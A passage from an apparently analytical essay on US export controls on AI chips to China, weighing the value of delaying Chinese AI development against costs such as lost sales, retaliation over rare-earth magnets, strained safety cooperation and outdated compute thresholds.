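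Some defences take years to put in place. McGuire's article notes that on 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency and large technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption because advances in AI had put current systems at risk. Extra months help with such work only if organisations start it promptly. In other fields, defence may not work even with better models. Pilz and colleagues suggest that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker, in which case a delay would mostly postpone the harm.

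A lead could also give American developers time to test a dangerous model without fear that a Chinese one will overtake them. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another, often with leads much shorter than seven months, so a lead over China does not make any of them slow down. The safety argument for export controls is therefore much stronger if the US government also has a way to make all American developers wait.

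The controls can also be useful in negotiations, because Washington can offer to relax them. China has less reason to make concessions in return as its own chips improve, so the offer is most valuable early on. Relaxing the controls would give up some of the delay they impose, so officials who want an agreement on AI safety should be willing to accept a smaller lead. They have little to offer China if they insist on the largest possible one.

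AI systems now do part of the work of developing new ones, which could make an early lead more valuable. Suppose an American developer is eight months ahead of a Chinese one when it builds a model that doubles the speed of its research. Over the next eight months, it makes as much progress as it would have made in 16 months at the old rate. The Chinese developer then builds a similar model and speeds up too. It is still eight months behind, but the gap in capability has doubled. If it also has too few chips to run as many AI researchers or experiments, it will fall more than eight months behind. Copying the leader's results would help it catch up.

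China's response to the controls can cancel their benefit. Suppose the American advantage in compute would be a steady 4 to 1 without controls and is 8 to 1 with them, but the controls provoke China into doubling its compute every five months while American compute doubles every six. The ratio falls back to 4 to 1 after 30 months, and from then on the United States is worse off than it would have been without controls. China reaches parity after 90 months. These numbers are hypothetical, and shortages of memory and chipmaking tools make growth that fast unlikely for now. But the example shows why someone who expects the critical period in AI to come within two or three years should value the controls more than someone who expects it in the late 2030s.

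### What the controls cost

Lost sales are the easiest cost to estimate. Selling the equivalent of 890,000 H200s at $27,000 each would bring in about $24 billion. By the estimate above, refusing to sell them preserves about seven months of delay, so each month costs about $3.4 billion in revenue. The real cost to Nvidia is much lower, because other customers would take many of the chips and Beijing has been keeping most of them out of China anyway.

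Retaliation could cost other industries more. China dominates the supply of rare-earth magnets, which makers of cars, motors and weapons need, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked the release of the H20 to a deal over them. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China's commerce ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies. Such threats are easy to make, and mineral controls have the same weakness as chip controls, because they encourage buyers to find substitutes. But a new mine takes years to open, and a car factory without magnets has to stop within weeks.

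The controls may also make it harder for the US and Chinese governments to cooperate on AI safety. AsiaOne reports that US Commerce Department officials raised the collection of American models' outputs when they met Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments. The two governments would distrust each other even without chip controls, so it is hard to say how much cooperation the controls have prevented.

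The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to hide what they are doing. In 2024 Tencent announced a model for generating video games, and the project's website later disappeared. Gupta and colleagues found what seemed to be the same project under a new name, in a paper that mentioned eight H100s but not Tencent. If more companies stop publishing such details, American analysts will find it harder to tell whether the controls work.

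Export controls also burden allies. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models, and the company withdrew them worldwide because it could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries that depend on American AI protect themselves partly by using open models, many of which are Chinese. The November licence requirements for chips going to countries such as Malaysia and Brazil give those governments a similar reason to look for other suppliers.

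### Limits that go out of date

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues warn in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) that better algorithms will soon make any fixed compute threshold obsolete. In 2024, for example, DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster 2.7 times the size of the 12,000,000 TPP limit on renting. If the compute needed for the same result halves every nine months, developers in December 2026 will need less than a sixth of what DeepSeek needed two years earlier. A data centre at the limit could then train a model as good as V3 in less than half the time DeepSeek took.

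That would be a serious failure if a model like V3 were dangerous enough to keep from China. But V3 is now far behind the frontier, and 12,000,000 TPP becomes a smaller share of a leading American cluster every year. Over time, a fixed limit therefore lets China build more capable models while keeping it further behind the United States.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel revise thresholds regularly and quickly. The panel would have grounds to lower a threshold whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than any earlier model. This approach suits a threshold meant to limit dangerous capabilities, but not one meant to preserve a lead.
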